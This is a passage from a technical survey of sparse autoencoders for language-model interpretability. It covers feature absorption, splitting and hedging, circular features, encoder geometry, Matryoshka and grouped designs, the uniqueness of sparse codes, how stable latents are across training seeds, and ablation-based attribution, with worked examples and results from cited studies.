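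Some evidence goes against the idea that a child feature sits inside its parent. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) examined 7,067 absorbing latents in 31 SAEs and found that none lay below its parent in the study's ordering of concepts. It describes absorption as an overlap between two concepts, neither of which contains the other. However, if the ordering depends on where the latents are active, this result is nearly guaranteed, because an absorbing latent is by definition active on tokens where its parent is not. The underlying features could still form a hierarchy. The study also found that each absorbing latent accounts for only about 1% of the tokens its parent misses, so recovering a general feature may require many latents.

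### Splitting and hedging

Feature splitting, which Bricken and colleagues described in 2023, happens when several specific latents replace a general one. Suppose that "dog" has four breeds, each appearing on 5% of tokens, and that every dog belongs to exactly one. A "dog" latent and four breed latents give an average of 0.40 active latents per token. If each breed latent includes the "dog" direction, the general latent is unnecessary and the average falls to 0.20. Splitting can be harmless. For example, a public Gemma dictionary has separate latents for words starting with a lowercase "l" and words starting with an uppercase "L", and a researcher who finds both can use them together.

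A sparsity penalty can also favour combined latents when the features are independent. If "red" and "triangle" each occur on 20% of tokens, two separate latents give an average of 0.40 active latents per token. Adding a "red triangle" latent for the 4% of tokens with both reduces this to $0.16 + 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.36$. This problem, called feature composition, comes from using the same penalty for every latent. A factorised prior with the right frequency for each latent would avoid it here, because the average negative log prior is 1.00 with two latents and 1.05 with three. In the hierarchy example, even such a prior gave the wrong code a better score.

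Feature hedging occurs when the dictionary has too few latents overall, so one latent may include part of a correlated feature that has no latent of its own. This differs from the mixing in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's SAEs, which occurred when too few latents could be active at once. In the running example, suppose there is room for only one latent, with a strength of 1 whenever the parent is present and no offset. A direction of $d_p$ leaves an average squared error of 0.25 on those tokens, because the child is present on a quarter of them. A direction of $d_p + 0.25\,d_c$ reduces the error to 0.1875, so minimising squared error favours the mixture.

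In *Feature Hedging*'s experiments, a single latent trained on a parent and child feature mixed them in about this proportion, and a stronger L1 penalty didn't prevent it. When the features were positively correlated but not parent and child, a strong enough penalty did prevent mixing, because a mixed latent would also have been active on inputs that contained only the second feature. When the features were negatively correlated, the latent included a negative component of the second feature, whatever the penalty.

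To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to trained SAEs and continued training both these and unmodified copies. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's direction should lose that part. They measured how much the old latents changed along the new latents' directions and subtracted the change along random directions. Hedging was worst in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer but still occurred at 65,536, the largest size they tested. When they added a single latent, it came to represent style sheets in web pages, and the old latent that lost the most represented the HTML attribute that links to them.

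| | Splitting | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Specific latents replace a general one | A general latent misses cases that specific latents cover | A latent includes part of a feature that has no latent |
| Main cause | Sparsity | Sparsity | Squared error |
| Relation between features | General and specific | Hierarchy, or close to it | Any correlation |
| Dictionaries most affected | Wide | Wide | Narrow |

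The word "absorption" has another meaning in Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, where a single family direction replaces the children. Suppose $k$ children are active at once, and each adds its own part, of squared length $\alpha^2$, to a shared direction. Separate latents incur a penalty of $k\lambda$ and leave no error. One family latent incurs only $\lambda$ but leaves an error of $k\alpha^2$, so it is cheaper when

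$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.5 for two active children and about 0.31 for five. The formula predicted the change to within 15% in all 30 synthetic settings. Too strong a penalty can therefore erase the specific features. In the corgi example, even a weak penalty damages the general feature.

### Features that never occur apart

Suppose the parent occurs only with the child, so both are present on the same 5% of tokens. If each feature has its own latent, an average of 0.10 latents are active per token. A single latent with direction $d_p + d_c$ reduces this to 0.05. If the two features' strengths always have the same ratio, the single latent also reconstructs every activation exactly. Squared error then can't separate the features, and every ordinary sparsity penalty favours the merged latent.

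More data in which the two features always appear together, with strengths that vary together, would not help separate them. That takes inputs in which only one is present or their strengths vary separately, or else evidence from outside the activations. For example, later layers might use the two directions for different purposes. But a researcher who set the single latent that merges them to zero would remove both features and couldn't tell which one had caused a change in the output.

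### Circles and other shapes

Some features need more than one direction. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) writes an activation as $x = \sum_i S_i f_i$, where the columns of $S_i$ span the feature's subspace and $f_i$ is a short list of coordinates. An ordinary feature has one coordinate. A circular feature has two, $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, which are strongly dependent because their squares add up to 1.

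*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B used such circles to answer questions that involve counting forward through the days or months. Engels (2025), in *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders*, says this refutes the hypothesis that every feature is one-dimensional.

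An SAE can represent the seven days of the week with seven latents, each pointing to one day's position on the circle. Only one latent is active for each day, whereas a code that uses the circle's two coordinates usually needs both. Sparsity therefore favours covering the circle with separate latents, which researchers call tiling. In synthetic tests, tiling slightly reduced an SAE's loss. The latents still have interpretable labels, but a list of them doesn't show the order of the days, which the model uses in its arithmetic. For a continuous circle, the loss may keep falling as latents are added, so a larger dictionary doesn't necessarily contain more features.

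Whether the weekdays form a ring is still in dispute. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) revisits them in Llama-3.1-8B, using 6,720 prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." The answer affects how well an SAE fits. On a ring, Tuesday is halfway between Monday and Wednesday. If each day is a separate spoke, a mixture of Monday and Wednesday needn't resemble Tuesday, and one latent per day may be a good description.

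### The geometry built into each encoder

Even without a sparsity penalty, an SAE's encoder limits which concepts can have their own latent. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes the activation functions in common encoders as projections, which move the weighted sums to the nearest list of values that satisfies a constraint. ReLU requires that no entry be negative. TopK adds the requirement that at most $k$ entries be nonzero. JumpReLU combines ReLU with a similar on-off step.

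A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can match a concept exactly only if such a boundary separates that concept from everything else. Suppose three concepts share a direction and differ only in strength, at 1, 2 and 3. A latent that is active at 2 but not at 1 is also active at 3, so no latent can be active for the middle concept alone.

TopK keeps the latents with the largest weighted sums. Without bias terms, doubling an activation doesn't change the order of these sums, so TopK distinguishes concepts by angle and not by length. TopK also keeps the same number of latents for every input, which is a poor fit if a concept such as truth needs one direction and a weekday needs two.

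Hindupur and colleagues found that SAEs missed concepts that violated these assumptions, in both synthetic data and real activations. Their design, SpaDE, allows for curved boundaries and for concepts with different numbers of dimensions, and it found concepts that the others missed. They conclude that no SAE suits every kind of concept. Choosing the right encoder is therefore difficult in practice, because it requires already knowing the geometry that researchers hoped to learn from the SAE.

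### Matryoshka SAEs

One remedy for absorption is to make general latents useful on their own. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train nested dictionaries together, with the loss

$$\sum_{m \in \mathcal M} \Big( \|x - \hat x_m\|^2 + \lambda S_m \Big),$$

where $\hat x_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents and $S_m$ is their sparsity penalty. With BatchTopK, which the researchers used for Gemma, the penalty term is absent.

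In the running example, let the small dictionary contain only the parent latent and the large one contain both latents. If the parent latent switches off when the child is present, the small dictionary fails to reconstruct the parent's direction on 5% of tokens, which raises its average squared error by 0.05. Absorption reduces the sparsity penalty by $0.05\lambda$ in each dictionary, so it lowers the combined loss only if $\lambda$ exceeds 0.5. In an ordinary SAE, absorption lowers the loss for any positive $\lambda$.

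Bussmann and colleagues trained nested dictionaries of 2,048 to 65,536 latents on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. With an average of 40 active latents per token, they compared as follows with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate, first-letter task | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Training time | Baseline | About 50% longer |

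Matryoshka SAEs were also better at removing one concept without disturbing others, and most of their scores improved or held steady as the dictionary grew. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that the nested design doesn't guarantee that different training runs will produce the same latents.

However, the small inner dictionaries are prone to hedging because they have too few latents. Hedging adds some of the child's direction to the parent latent's encoder weights, while absorption subtracts some. *Feature Hedging* therefore proposes balancing the two by giving the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss. With one parent and three equally common children, a weight of 0.25 almost eliminated both problems. No single weight worked perfectly when the children had different frequencies. On Gemma, the best compromise gave each dictionary about 0.75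 times the weight of the next larger one. This produced better results than both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs on single-latent classification, splitting and one of two concept-removal tests. Higher inner weights worked better on the other removal test, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

### Hierarchies and groups

A more direct approach builds the hierarchy into the SAE. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) attaches a small SAE to each latent of a larger one. The small SAE runs only if its parent latent is active, and it then activates one of its own latents, called a child. A corgi is represented as the "dog" direction plus a correction for the breed, so the "corgi" latent can't be active unless the "dog" latent is. In the paper, one parent latent for marriage had children for engagement and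 divorce.

The researchers trained this design on a billion activations from Gemma 2 2B. It explained more variance than an ordinary TopK SAE and preserved the model's predictions better, with little extra computation. A code with $k$ active parents can also contain $k$ active children, so comparisons with an ordinary SAE must account for the extra active latents. The design also assumes that each parent needs only one child at a time, which suits dog breeds better than properties that can occur together.

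Recognising a hierarchy in a trained dictionary is harder. *Tree SAE* (2026) shows that a child latent's encoder weights can end up nearly perpendicular to its parent's direction, so comparing the two can't distinguish real parent-child pairs from false ones.

For circles and other shapes, the natural remedy is to select latents in groups. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) describes block-sparse featurizers, which give each concept a block of several directions and limit the number of active blocks, but let the coordinates within an active block vary freely. A weekday circle then takes one block of two directions instead of seven latents. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that, when activations contain a single feature, a wide enough block can recover the feature's whole subspace. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*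 (2026) reports that grouping improves recovery of such shapes and shortens descriptions of activations.

Grouping features into blocks lets features within a block depend on one another in any way, but still assumes that the blocks are independent. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) derives the penalty on active blocks as a MAP estimate under independent spike-and-slab priors, one for each block. If "dog" and "corgi" share a block, the block is active on 20% of tokens however its directions represent the two features, so absorption doesn't lower the penalty. Separating the two features doesn't lower it either, because the penalty depends only on the block's total strength, and a rotated pair of directions gives exactly the same result. If the two features are in different blocks, absorption lowers the penalty again.

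### The case for a factorised prior

Independence is a reasonable starting assumption when nobody knows how features depend on one another. A dictionary of 65,536 latents has more than two billion pairs, and a prior that specified the wrong relations could also distort the features. A factorised prior keeps training simple, and the tests with two correlated features show that the data can correct it. Bussmann and colleagues argue that absorption comes from a short-sighted training objective rather than a fundamental limit of SAEs. Their method reduced absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 with the same encoder and an ordinary sparsity limit, which is good evidence for their claim.

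The defence depends on conditions that real dictionaries may not meet. The two-feature SAE had a latent for every feature. But Chanin and colleagues think language-model SAEs almost certainly have fewer latents than the model has features, and that nearly every feature is correlated with others. They suspect hedging helps explain why SAEs often do worse than simple classifiers trained directly on activations, though they haven't shown how much of the gap it accounts for.

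Assuming that features occur independently is a workable default for exploring what a model represents, especially with nested dictionaries, but it is much less reliable for deciding that a feature is absent. A monitor that relied on a single "deception" latent could miss cases for which the dictionary had learned a more specific latent, so it would need testing on labelled examples of those cases.

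## Whether the data determine a single set of features

If an SAE marks 80 latents as active on a token, a different 80 might have explained the activation just as well. That depends on whether the sparsest code is unique for a known dictionary, whether the activations determine the dictionary, and, if they do, whether training finds it. None of these conditions implies the others.

### When the sparsest code is unique

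The mutual coherence of a dictionary is the largest overlap between any two of its directions:

$$\mu = \max_{i \neq j} |d_i \cdot d_j| .$$

Suppose a code reproduces an activation exactly and has $k$ active entries. No other exact code has $k$ or fewer active entries if

$$k < \frac12\left(1 + \frac1\mu\right).$$

The proof is short. If a second code with at most $k$ active entries gave the same activation, the difference $w$ between the two codes would have at most $2k$ nonzero entries, and $\sum_j w_j d_j$ would be zero. Let $w_i$ be the largest entry of $w$ in absolute value. Projecting the sum onto $d_i$ gives

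$$|w_i| = \Big|\sum_{j \neq i} (d_i \cdot d_j)\, w_j\Big| \le (2k-1)\,\mu\,|w_i| ,$$

so $2k \ge 1 + 1/\mu$, which contradicts the condition.

Consider 65,536 directions in 4,096 dimensions. The lowest coherence that $N$ directions in $d$ dimensions could have is

$$\sqrt{\frac{N-d}{d(N-1)}} = \sqrt{\frac{61{,}440}{4{,}096 \times 65{,}535}} \approx 0.015 .$$

The bound is then about 33.5, so it guarantees uniqueness for at most 33 active features. The limit is lower for real dictionaries. Random directions would have a coherence of about 0.1, which lowers the limit to five, and a single pair of near-duplicates with an overlap of 0.9 lowers it to one.

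The condition is sufficient but not necessary. It depends only on the pair of directions that overlap most, and it allows for the case where all the overlaps add up in the most harmful way. In the earlier example of three directions in a plane, the coherence is 0.5, so the bound covers only codes with one active entry. The activation $(1, \sqrt3)$ has the two-entry code $(2, 2, 0)$, and if negative strengths are allowed, it also has the sparser code $(0, 0, -2)$. Most SAEs don't allow negative strengths, so $(2, 2, 0)$ is the unique sparsest code even though the bound doesn't cover it.

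If the directions are random, codes remain unique with many more active entries. Any 4,096 random directions are linearly independent with probability 1, so two different codes with up to 2,048 active entries each can't produce the same activation. But finding such a code could require an impossibly long search, and because an SAE's reconstruction is never exact, many codes fit almost equally well. Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, gives a more practical limit. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) requires the number of dimensions to exceed a constant times $k \log(N/k)$. If the constant is 2, this allows about 400 active features in the example. So for a dictionary without many near-duplicates, the uniqueness of the code is probably the least worrying of the three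 problems.

### Recovering the dictionary

An SAE has to learn its dictionary, and the theoretical guarantees are weaker for this than when the dictionary is known. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyse a simplified SAE with no added constants, no sparsity penalty, and encoder weights equal to its dictionary directions. Each true feature is absent with probability $S$, independently of the others. They prove that, as $S$ approaches 1 and if there are exactly as many latents as features, only the true dictionary minimises the loss, apart from the order of the latents. This is because, when features are this rare, an activation that contains any feature almost always contains just one, and so points along that feature's direction.

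With less sparsity, the true directions can still minimise the loss in their analysis, but the codes are wrong. In one of their examples, three directions lie in a plane at 120 degrees, with true strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0. Part of this error is unavoidable. As in the earlier example, subtracting the same amount from every strength leaves the activation unchanged, so the sparsest exact code is $(0.4, 0.2, 0)$, and no search for a sparse code would find the third feature. Such a search would find the second feature, though, so the SAE misses that one because of its encoder.

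The theorem also requires that no two directions have a positive dot product. A $d$-dimensional space can contain at most $2d$ such directions, or 8,192 in the example above, so the proof doesn't cover the wide dictionaries that researchers train on language models. The theorem's main prediction still seems to hold beyond that limit. In a synthetic test with 200 features in 20 dimensions, Cui and colleagues found that each latent responded to fewer true features as the features became rarer.

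The proposed remedy for less sparse features is to weight the reconstruction error so that entries of the activation that mix many features count for less. The mixing is unknown in practice, so the method uses variance as a substitute and gives more weight to high-variance entries. Across the 12 layers of Pythia-160M, this raised the average automatic interpretability score by 3.8 percentage points, with gains of 0.8 to 6.9 points per layer. To compute the score, one language model describes a latent from the texts that activate it most, and another uses the description to predict whether other texts will activate it. A better score is only indirect evidence that the latents match true features. Unlike whitening, which reduces the influence of high-variance directions, this weighting increases it, so the method may be a poor choice for models with massive activations.

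Extra latents create a different difficulty. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, allow the encoder and decoder to have separate weights. When features are rare enough, the reconstruction loss is close to a sum with one term per true feature,

$$\sum_i m_i \,\big\| d_i - \hat D\,\sigma(W d_i) \big\|^2 ,$$

where $W$ holds the encoder's weights, $\sigma$ is its activation function, $\hat D$ is the learned dictionary and $m_i$ depends on how often feature $i$ occurs alone and how strong it is. The sum is zero whenever the SAE reproduces each true direction by itself. With more latents than features, many dictionaries do this, and some contain none of the true directions.

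Two features in a plane are enough to show how. Let the true directions be $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and take three latents along

$$a = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1, 1), \qquad b = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1, -1), \qquad -b .$$

This SAE reconstructs every activation exactly if each latent's encoder weights equal its direction. It represents $(1, 0)$ as $a$ and $b$ at a strength of 0.71 each, although neither is a feature. An L1 penalty would favour the true dictionary if the features usually occur apart, because the true dictionary represents $(1, 0)$ with a total strength of 1, compared with 1.41 for the false one. A TopK limit of one active latent would also rule out the false dictionary, but a limit of two would not. Identifying the features therefore depends on the sparsity rule, because reconstruction alone can't do it.

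Tang and colleagues propose feature anchoring, which pulls some latents towards known directions. They tested it on synthetic activations with 1,000 features, about 10 active at a time, in 768 dimensions. A TopK SAE recovered 84.9% of the non-anchor features at a cosine similarity above 0.95, and anchoring raised this to 87.6%. On image embeddings from the vision model CLIP, where the average embedding of each ImageNet class stood in for a true feature, 30 anchors raised recovery from 0% to 24%. This larger gain is harder to interpret because, if the class averages resemble one another, a latent that matches one may count as a match for several. Anchoring also requires labelled examples, and one attraction of SAEs is that they need none.

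### Where training gets stuck

Even if the true dictionary has the lowest loss, training may not reach it. Tang and colleagues give an example with two perpendicular features and two latents. One latent responds equally to both features and has the direction $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, while the other is dead, meaning it never fires. Each feature's reconstruction is $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, with a squared error of $\tfrac12$, so the total error is 1. No change to the live latent can bring the total below 1, and the dead latent receives no gradient, so training would stop there even though a perfect solution exists.

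At such points, which they call spurious partial minima, changing only the encoder or only the decoder doesn't lower the loss as long as each latent keeps responding to the same features. They prove that if an encoder can produce a given division of the features among the latents, and some latent gets at least two features, then that division has a spurious partial minimum. They explain feature absorption, among other patterns, this way. The proof shows that there are many of these minima, but not how often training gets stuck in one. Changing the encoder and decoder together may allow training to escape some of them.

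A common precaution is to restart dead latents, pointing them at whatever the SAE reconstructs worst. Tang and colleagues did this for an SAE with 131,072 latents on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and got a lower final loss than with standard training.

Synthetic data can show whether an SAE misses features because of its training method or because the data contain too little information. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average. They gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK SAE recovered only 3 of the 3,200, but explained about two thirds of the variance. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to recover the features,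 so BatchTopK failed because of its looser sparsity limit or its training.

They then made some features far rarer than others, as in real models. All four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features, and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered 7 to 9%. The recovered features were almost all the most frequent ones, which fits Vafaii and colleagues' point that ordinary gradient descent learns rare features slowly.

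These conditions were harsh in that active features interfered strongly with one another. Random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1, so 19 other active features interfere with each reading by a little under half of a feature's usual strength. With 80 active features in 4,096 dimensions, the interference would be about 0.14 of that strength. In Tang and colleagues' easier test, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs did about as well as TopK. The test was also lenient because its features were independent, and correlated features cause errors of their own.

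### Codes predicted in one pass

Statisticians call an SAE's one-pass encoding amortised inference, because the work of learning the encoder is spread over all later inputs. The amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's code and the best code for the same dictionary. Mencattini and colleagues point out that this gap can arise because the encoder is too simple to produce the best codes or because training has not fitted it well enough.

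O'Neill and colleagues prove that the simplicity of the usual encoder alone causes a gap. Their theorem applies when the dictionary has more directions than dimensions, at least two features are active at once, and compressed sensing could recover the code. The encoder computes one weighted sum per latent, but all these sums come from the same few thousand numbers in the activation, so they can't vary independently. Applying a function such as ReLU to each sum separately can't correct all of them. In the example of the three directions in a plane, no weights gave exact codes both when one latent was active and when two were.

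The classical alternative is matching pursuit, which builds the code one latent at a time. It picks the direction that overlaps most with the activation, subtracts that direction's contribution, and repeats on the remainder. Orthogonal matching pursuit also refits all the strengths after each pick. On $(2, 0)$ it picks $d_1$ at strength 2, which reconstructs the activation exactly, and stops. On $(1, \sqrt3)$, with only positive strengths allowed, $d_1$ and $d_2$ tie, so it picks one and then the other, and the refit returns $(2, 2, 0)$, which is also exact.

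When the coherence condition holds, orthogonal matching pursuit always finds the sparsest code, but it is slower than an SAE's encoder. Each step compares the remainder with the whole dictionary, which takes about as much work as one encoder pass, so a code with 80 active latents takes roughly 80 times as long. Researchers can still train an ordinary SAE, then use its dictionary with matching pursuit, or with a faster approximation called gradient pursuit, only when they analyse the activations.

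O'Neill and colleagues compared SAEs with other methods on synthetic data with 16 features in 8 dimensions and three features active at a time. When they supplied the true dictionary, sparse coding, which solves for each code, gave the highest correlation with the true codes, followed by an encoder with an extra hidden layer and then the SAE's encoder. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding beat the SAE by about 10% at recovering both the codes and the feature directions. The gap was larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions.

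On GPT-2, the results favoured a better encoder more than a full search:

| Method | Reconstruction error | Average active latents | Median interpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.061 | 35.7 | About 0.6 |
| Encoder with a hidden layer | 0.055 | 31.1 | 0.83 |
| Sparse coding, 100 steps | 0.070 | 18.6 | About 0.6 |

The sparse coding figures are hard to compare with the others because sparse coding produced much sparser codes and the researchers say they had not optimised it for this scale. They conclude that simple encoders aren't necessary for interpretable features. This addresses the concern that a stronger encoder would find meaningless features, but not Bricken and colleagues' concern that it might find features the network can't access. Their concern remains because a description can predict when a latent is active whether or not the network uses that latent.

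### The same data with a different seed

SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different features, so either the data don't determine a single dictionary or training doesn't always find it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. With 131,000 latents on one MLP of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared between runs. They saw the same problem in several layers of three language models, with two datasets and several types of SAE. TopK SAEs shared fewer of their latents between runs than ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, even at the same sparsity.

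The percentage depends on what counts as shared. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), which follows Paulo and Belrose's method, pairs the latents of two SAEs one to one. It counts a pair as shared only if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder directions both produce that pair, each with a cosine similarity above 0.7. A looser test that checks only the decoder directions gives higher figures. Neither test is very strict, since a similarity of 0.7 allows two directions to be up to about 45 degrees apart.

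In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) used the looser test to measure how often each latent reappears. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but this varied widely. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

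When Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to make up for their lower activity, the reconstruction and the model's predictions still suffered much less. Unstable latents tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation, and stable ones to phrases and broader meanings. The removal result seems to conflict with Delisle and Tan's finding that the most important latents are the least reproducible, which they traced to one dominant direction. But Delisle and Tan removed latents one at a time, while Gerasimov and colleagues removed random groups. Removing the dominant direction also had little effect on how reproducible the dictionary was as a whole. In GPT-2, 44% of latents matched across runs with the direction removed and 46.5% with it left in.

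More training did not solve the problem. The unstable share fell at first, then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The type of SAE made a larger difference:

| SAE | Average active latents | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
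| TopK trained at several limits | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

As with the dominant direction, L1's penalty on total strength seems to help runs agree. But agreement between runs doesn't show that the latents are correct, because a penalty can lead every run to the same wrong answer. In Tang and colleagues' synthetic test, the ReLU SAE recovered none of the true features at the 0.95 threshold, while TopK recovered about 85%.

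### Directions that change within a space that doesn't

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the space spanned by one run's unstable latents accounts for those of other runs almost as well as for that run's own, so the unstable latents weren't simply noise. The researchers suggest that different runs describe the same region of activation space with different sets of directions.

This happened in a synthetic test with 80 features in general positions in 32 dimensions and another 20 in a single plane. Different runs recovered the 80 almost perfectly. The 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the runs largely found the same plane. When so many directions lie in two dimensions, many choices of latents reconstruct the activations about equally well.

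In GPT-2, however, the recurring space is large. The unstable latents effectively occupy about 60% of the layer's 768 dimensions, or 450 to 500, and a random space of that size would capture about 60% of any direction. The match across runs is better than chance, but it narrows down the possible features much less than the plane does in the synthetic test. The researchers also caution that some unstable latents may have other causes.

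Their remedy is to pool the latents from several runs, remove near-duplicates, and initialize a new SAE with the ones that reappear most often. After brief training, the new SAE reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE, and most of its latents were stable. Agreement between runs can therefore increase without much loss in reconstruction, though this method requires training several SAEs first.

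### Trained SAEs against partly random ones

Researchers usually judge an SAE on real activations by its reconstruction, the interpretability of its latents, and how well these work in classifiers and edits. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether good scores require learned features, by training SAEs in which some parts stayed at or near random values:

- With a frozen decoder, the latents' directions are random and never change.
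- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point.
- With a frozen encoder, the weights that determine what a latent responds to are random, and only the thresholds and the decoder are trained.

The main tests used 73,728 latents on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents, averaged over three seeds. Each classifier uses one latent, and the editing score comes from RAVEL.

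| SAE | Variance explained | Classifier accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 72.1% | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 78.5% | 65.9% | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 57.0% | 69.2% | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 47.5% | 63.8% | 0.641 |

The interpretability scores were also close, at 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual tests are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features, and they describe this as a criticism of the tests rather than a judgment about SAEs.

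Their conclusion about the tests is convincing, but the baselines are only partly random, because each one still trains a large part of the SAE. Classifiers use only the latents' strengths, which come from the encoder, so freezing the decoder should do little harm to classification. In editing, where directions matter more, the SAE with a frozen decoder did much worse than the trained SAE. Its random directions also came from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, so they already contained some information about the model.

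The soft-frozen decoder has even more freedom, because a minimum cosine similarity of 0.8 lets each direction turn by up to 37 degrees from its starting position. Among 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the closest one to any given feature has a similarity of only about 0.09, but a 37-degree turn can raise this to about 0.67. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a decoder has practically no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with an arbitrary feature. This is true of the starting directions, but partial alignment may still be enough for a successful edit. When they raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, the editing score fell only to 0.681, so this freedom probably doesn't explain the whole result.

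The averages also understate how often the trained SAEs were better. Across the layers and models tested, they were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on classification and 20 of 30 on editing. Each comparison used only three seeds, so the tests could easily have missed small real differences.

Agreement between seeds is a more demanding test, because two frozen decoders with different seeds would share almost no directions. In a related check, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 model with random weights. Few of the latents were stable, but their interpretability scores could still be high. A plausible description is therefore weak evidence that a latent reflects something the network has learned. The evidence is stronger if the latent also reappears across seeds.

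### Whether the features need to be unique

Paulo and Belrose propose treating SAE latents as a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" rather than a complete list of the features the model uses. Two different dictionaries can both be useful, just as different pairs of axes can describe the same plane. A researcher who wants to steer a model or detect a topic needs a latent that works on new examples, whether or not another training run would find it.

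This is a good reply when the task provides its own test, but the test needs to include a comparison with a partly random dictionary. If that dictionary does equally well, the result can't be credited to the learned features. Groups of latents might also be meaningful even if single ones aren't. Korznikov and colleagues tested this with classifiers that used five latents instead of one, and the trained SAEs beat the best baseline by only 3.0 to 7.9%.

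The reply doesn't help with claims about the network itself. When researchers count a model's features, say that the model lacks one, or identify a single latent as the concept it uses, they assume that another equally good dictionary would give the same answer. They can check this by training several SAEs and reporting only the findings that recur. For unstable latents, a claim about the space they span may be safer than a claim about any one direction in it.

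## Attributing an output to a few active features

Attribution scores estimate how much less probable a model's answer would have been without each active latent.

### The effect of removing one latent

Suppose a model reads a prompt and writes a completion $C$. The log-loss of the completion is $L = -\log p(C)$, which is low when the completion was probable. The effect of latent $i$ is the change in this loss when researchers ablate the latent:

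$$\Delta L_i = L(\text{latent } i \text{ ablated}) - L(\text{unchanged}).$$

If ablating the latent cuts the completion's probability from 50% to 25%, the effect is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. A negative effect means the latent made the completion less probable.

Zero ablation subtracts $z_i d_i$ from the activation. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) applied it to latents in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B that appeared, from their weights, to promote a recognisable group of tokens. The ablation changed the score of each latent's main token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. For other latents of matched size that were active at the same position, the median change was 0.02 to 0.13.

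Mean ablation, which replaces a latent's value with its average, can give a very different result from zero ablation. If a latent has a strength of 5 on this token and 4.8 on average, zero ablation removes all 5 and measures the effect of having the feature at all, while mean ablation removes only 0.2 and measures the effect of what is unusual about this prompt. For a latent that is almost always off, the average is near zero, so the two methods give nearly the same result. Delisle and Tan found that a large effect under zero ablation may also come from a latent that merely helps reconstruct a dominant direction. Patching takes the replacement value from another prompt instead.

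Each ablation requires its own run of the model. Ablating 2 million latents for each of 300 completions would take 600 million runs, or more than two months at 100 per second. Testing each token separately multiplies the number of runs by the number of tokens. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token for one prompt of 1,024 tokens in the language model Chinchilla 70B.

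### Estimating every effect at once

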